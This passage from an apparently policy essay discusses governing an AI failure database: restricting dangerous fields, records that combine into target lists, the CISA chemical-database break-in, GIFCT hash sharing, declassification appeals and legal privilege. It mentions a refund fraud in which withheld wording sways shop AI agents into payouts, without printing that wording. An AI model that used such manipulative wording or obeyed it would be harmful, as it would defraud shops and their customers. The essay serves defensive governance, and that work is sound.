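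The safest course may be to restrict the data needed to retrain a model for harm, rather than the record. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that releasing a model openly is less worrying if researchers have adequately controlled that data. The model's name would then be less useful to an attacker. This works only if the data isn't already public, and it doesn't address the refund wording, which requires no retraining.

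### Harmless records that become dangerous together

The test so far applies to one field of one record at a time, but an attacker can read the whole database. Suppose one public record lists the type of model a group of shops uses, a second reports that persuasive customers can sway this type of model, and a third shows that most of those shops have no payment limit. Each record is useful and fairly harmless on its own, but together they form a list of easy targets.

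McKernon and colleagues fear that a data centre's location and the identities of people who work with a model's weights could attract thieves and saboteurs. Both may already be public, since a local newspaper may report the location and an engineer may mention his work with the weights on a professional networking site. But a register that put both on one page would save an intruder a lot of work.

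Staff can't check every combination by hand. A database with 1,000 records has 499,500 possible pairs, and the shop example involves a combination of three. Staff can more practically compare each new record with existing ones about the same system, cause or organisation. If a combination reveals too much, the keeper can make one field less specific, for example by replacing "clothing shops in Portugal" with "retailers".

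Keepers can also watch how people use the records. Bloomfield and colleagues propose monitoring software that would, among other things, flag unusual combinations of datasets, though they admit that it would need a good model of normal behaviour to avoid false alarms. The keeper would also need to identify its readers, which an anonymous public archive doesn't do.

For an AI incident database, a reasonable compromise is to leave individual public records open but require an account to download the whole collection. A patient attacker could still copy the records one by one, but the keeper could limit how many pages each visitor can load in an hour. The limits should be generous, because most people who want the whole collection will be researchers studying how AI systems fail.

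## What access tiers cost and where they fail

A database operator that withholds the dangerous fields of its records still has to store them, usually together and already sorted. In January 2024 an intruder broke into a US government system that held similar information about which chemical plants stored dangerous substances and how they guarded them.

### The break-in at CISA's chemical database

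CISA, the cybersecurity agency, ran the system, called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, a basic survey could include a plant's address, the quantity of each chemical and the type of container. High-risk plants added an assessment of their weaknesses and a security plan, which could describe their fences, locks and alarms. They also sent people's names and other personal details, sometimes including passport numbers, so the government could check for terrorist ties before those people entered restricted areas.

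The intruder installed a web shell, a program for running commands remotely, on a network device made by Ivanti and used it several times over two days. CISA's investigators found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the device or taken any data. The agency had encrypted the records and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. CISA (2024) nevertheless warned companies that had submitted information between June 2007 and July 2023 that someone might have seen it.

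There is no evidence that this restricted database leaked. The case is only weak evidence that such databases attract attackers, because the intruder got in through flaws in a widely used product and may not have known what it gave access to. But one break-in put 16 years of submissions at risk. The leak formula in the previous section counts only authorised readers, so it leaves out the risk of break-ins.

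Encryption seems to have worked here, and deleting the data would have reduced the risk further. Dark Reading's *Threat Actor May Have Accessed Sensitive Info on CISA Chemical App* notes that the programme behind the database had expired in July 2023, six months before the break-in. The keeper of an AI failure database could delete the steps for reproducing a failure once nobody runs the affected models, while keeping the description of its cause and fix.

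Holding less information can make it harder to warn people after a breach. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people it checked, so it had to ask the plants to warn them voluntarily. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* reports that CISA didn't officially disclose the break-in until June, nearly five months after it happened, although officials had confirmed it to reporters from March. The keeper of an AI database should warn contributors within days, even if it doesn't yet know whether anyone took the records, so that affected firms can protect themselves.

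### A database that outsiders can't audit

A keeper can close a record because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Civil society groups have raised this problem for years with the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body that Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter founded.

GIFCT's members share a database of hashes, which are numbers calculated from files. When one company finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's hash and a label describing the content. Other members can then check their own sites for the same video. GIFCT says that nobody can rebuild the original from its hash, and that some hashes also match slightly altered copies. The database held hashes of 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT (2025).

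Only technology companies can use the database. In a letter to the four founders, published by APC, civil society groups objected that the database "cannot be objectively evaluated" by outsiders. They worried that companies might be censoring lawful speech or destroying evidence of war crimes. A second letter, published by CDT (2020), cited a "persistent lack of transparency". The groups complained that they couldn't check for abuse, which is different from having found any.

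GIFCT's *Do governments have access to the database?* (2022) advises people with questions about specific content to ask the member companies. It also explains that hashing removes any link to the platform the content came from. This protects users' privacy, but someone whose video disappears may not know which company to ask.

GIFCT has since become more open. It publishes its inclusion rules and an annual transparency report, and members can dispute one another's labels. VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes recommendations on transparency and accuracy that GIFCT developed with START, a research consortium on terrorism, and planned to adopt during 2025. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits GIFCT with human-rights checks and advisory bodies, but stresses that such checks must be continuous.

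These steps let outsiders judge the rules but not whether the entries follow them. To check the entries, an independent auditor would need a random sample of the original files, which the member companies would have to supply. An AI failure database would be easier to audit because the keeper has the withheld text. An auditor could compare each withheld field with the keeper's written reason and publish how often the reason justified withholding the text, without revealing the text itself.

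### Secrets that outlast their reasons

The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret by how much its release could damage national security. People who want a document released can ask the agency that classified it and, if the agency refuses or doesn't answer in time, appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies.

The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from ISOO, the office that oversees classification, shows that the panel ruled on 33 documents that fiscal year, releasing 20 in full and six in part and keeping seven closed. Agencies had kept one group of the released documents, about US involvement in Laos in 1961, entirely secret for over 60 years.

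The panel decided 14 appeals that year, some covering several documents, and had about 1,200 waiting. At that rate, it would need about 86 years to decide them all. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) attributes more than half of the pending appeals to agencies that missed a deadline for answering.

Even official support may not be enough to make a record public. The 9/11 Commission wanted the government to release its 7,000-word summary of intelligence briefings to the president and 17 interview transcripts. Both were still classified when the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) appeared, more than two decades after the attacks.

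None of this shows what share of all secrets is unnecessary. People presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so the panel's 33 documents aren't a fair sample. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) observed in its analysis of an earlier ISOO report that no mechanism existed for measuring that share. The cost is also uncertain. infoDOCKET cites an official estimate of over $18.39 billion a year from the 2017 report, but ISOO now finds agencies' spending figures too erratic to support firm conclusions.

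Expiry dates are the simplest remedy. US agencies must normally declassify historically valuable records after 25 years unless an exemption applies, but the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) keeps a list of approved exemptions that extends to records 50 and 75 years old. AI failure records need a much shorter period because developers replace their models often. A keeper that reviewed each of 1,000 restricted records every six months would have to make 2,000 decisions a year, or about eight per working day. If records opened automatically unless someone renewed the restriction, staff would need to review only those they wanted to keep closed.

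Automatically opening a record that could help someone make a biological weapon would be reckless. The keeper could exempt a few categories of such records but should need an outside panel's approval, as US agencies do for their exemptions.

Outside review works only if the reviewers have enough time and their decisions affect later cases. In August, ISOO (2026) told agencies to update their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings. The panel can also send overdue cases back to agencies, which then have up to another year to answer. The new procedures include no penalty for missing this second deadline. Software could speed up some of the review. By June 2024, the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables for release.

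A public index would help people find restrictions to appeal. For each restricted entry, it could give a number, a broad category, the date of the restriction, the reason and the expiry date. Having to write a reason would also make people more careful about what they restrict. When ISOO examined nine guides that tell officials what to classify, it found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons or left too much to the user's judgment.

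### People who could have helped

Access rules can also exclude people who would have found or fixed a problem. A dispute over GISAID, a global database of virus data that scientists use to update vaccines, shows how much power a database's operator can have over its users. The journal *Science* reported that GISAID had cut off researchers who criticised it. GISAID denied this but promised to improve its governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *Global virus database GISAID pledges clarity on operations*.

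A researcher who depends on a database may hesitate to criticise the organisation that can revoke her access. The organisation should therefore have to give written reasons when it revokes access, and someone independent should hear any appeal. The researcher could keep her access until the appeal is decided, unless there is an immediate danger.

Most excluded people were never admitted. Small developers may not be able to afford membership or the security it requires. A foreign researcher may be excluded because of her country's laws, as Chinese firms in Microsoft's early-notice programme were. Wei and Heim include users and victims among the people who can report incidents, but people who can submit reports often can't read those filed by others. A customer who lost money to a faulty agent might recognise the same fault in another company's record if she could see it.

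The harm from exclusion is hard to measure because nobody knows which fixes the excluded people would have found. A database's keeper is likely to underestimate it, since a missed fix is less likely to make headlines than a leak. Independent specialists exposed OpenAI's agents on the German website using public evidence, which suggests that outsiders matter.

A restricted group can grow, as GIFCT has. It had 44 member companies in November 2026 (GIFCT, 2026). GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that seven platforms joined in 2025, including Anthropic and TikTok. Admitting a new member is less risky when the shared records are only hashes.

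The keeper of an AI database could try the same method with the refund wording by sending small firms a hash of it to compare with hashes of their customers' messages. A match would reveal an attempted fraud without showing the firm the wording in advance. But changing a single word would change the hash, so this would catch only thieves who copied the wording exactly. A looser comparison would catch more thieves but would probably also let an attacker learn more about the original.

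Foreign researchers could run tests in a secure environment like the one proposed for pathogen data, without receiving the records themselves.

### When a candid report becomes evidence

Companies that suffer a cyberattack often ask a lawyer to manage the investigation. In the United States, attorney-client privilege generally protects confidential communications with a lawyer giving legal advice, including those with investigators who help the lawyer. A related rule protects many documents prepared for an expected lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, but either can keep a frank report out of court.

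Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied the effects in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, drawing on over 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and often restricted investigators' direct contact with the company. Lawyers also frequently refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing, and increasingly told investigators not to write a final report. One investigator recalled a company lawyer who specialised in real estate and knew nothing about the security standards for payment cards.

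The practice is common. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020 (cited in Schwarcz and colleagues). A company will find it harder to learn from an investigation that nobody wrote up, though the interviews can't show how many later attacks succeeded because of a missing report.

Court rulings have made lawyers more cautious. Route Fifty's *Lawyers may be limiting threat info sharing* (2022) describes how lawyers further limited written reports after a federal court ordered a company to give its investigators' report to people suing it. *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a guide from the law firm Debevoise, warns that courts have continued to narrow legal privilege. A court may see a widely distributed report as an ordinary business document, and a company can lose privilege by sharing a report with an outsider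 such as its insurer. Sending the full report to an AI incident database could have the same effect and increase the company's legal risk, even if the database's readers are trustworthy.

A safe harbour suits a database better than privilege because it protects companies that report, whereas privilege encourages them to tell as few people as possible. Kolt and colleagues recommend safe harbours for developers who fear that disclosure will increase their legal exposure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) goes further, proposing that private bodies authorised by the government certify developers that opt in. Those developers would be protected from civil claims over customers' misuse of their models.

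The main objection is that such protection can shield negligence. Suppose the thief in the refund fraud had also emptied customers' accounts, and an engineer at the delivery company had warned managers a month before the fraud that nothing checked the agent's payments. If the only surviving record of the warning was in a protected report, the customers might be unable to prove that the company knew. A different objection applies to Ball's proposal, under which a developer with a lenient certifier could escape claims that a court would have upheld.

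Aviation's limited immunity doesn't protect the worst conduct. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest another kind of limit, in which material produced while responding to an incident stays confidential, whether or not a lawyer was involved, but the company must disclose specific evidence and analysis. In the refund case, the investigators' frank discussion of why nobody had acted could stay confidential, but the company would have to disclose the logs and the technical cause. The engineer's warning could still be used in court because it was written before the incident.

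This is probably the best proposal, but a lot depends on what companies must disclose. If the required list is as short as California's incident form, victims would learn very little. If it is long, the fear that made companies write less would return.

### What a database operator could measure

Few of the schemes in the earlier sections publish enough for anyone to tell whether their restrictions work. An operator could publish five measures without revealing a dangerous record:

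| Measure | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fix | Days until a fix passes its tests, and until affected firms install it | The operator may share the easiest flaws most widely |
| Repeated failures | Firms harmed by a cause already on file, as a share of firms running similar systems | Better reporting can look like more failures |
| Leaks | Known leaks and break-ins, and how long each took to discover | Nobody counts a leak that goes unnoticed |
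| Refused requests | Refusals and waiting times, by type of applicant and country | People who expect a refusal may not apply |
| Appeals | The share that succeed, and how long they take | People may appeal only against the weakest decisions |

Hoefer observes that, for the false tip to the Philadelphia police, elapsed time could be measured from at least three different starting points. So the operator should record when an incident happened, when someone noticed it and when each group of readers learned of it.

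Reviewing a random sample of restricted fields would avoid the main problem with appeals. If outside reviewers examined 100 randomly chosen restricted fields from a large database and concluded that 30 should be open, they would probably open between 21% and 39% of all the restricted fields if they reviewed every one. FAS found that government secrecy lacked this kind of estimate, and reviewers could produce one for an AI database every year.

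It is harder to find out whether wider access leads to faster fixes, because an operator may give more people access to the most urgent flaws. For records where it can't decide whether to admit another 20 researchers, the operator could choose at random between admitting them immediately and waiting six weeks. Suppose it does this for 40 records, 20 in each group, and developers fix 14 of the early-access flaws within six weeks but only eight of the others. That would be encouraging, though the difference could be partly luck. Leaks would probably be too rare to compare in such a small trial, so the operator would still have to estimate how wider access affects the risk of leaks.
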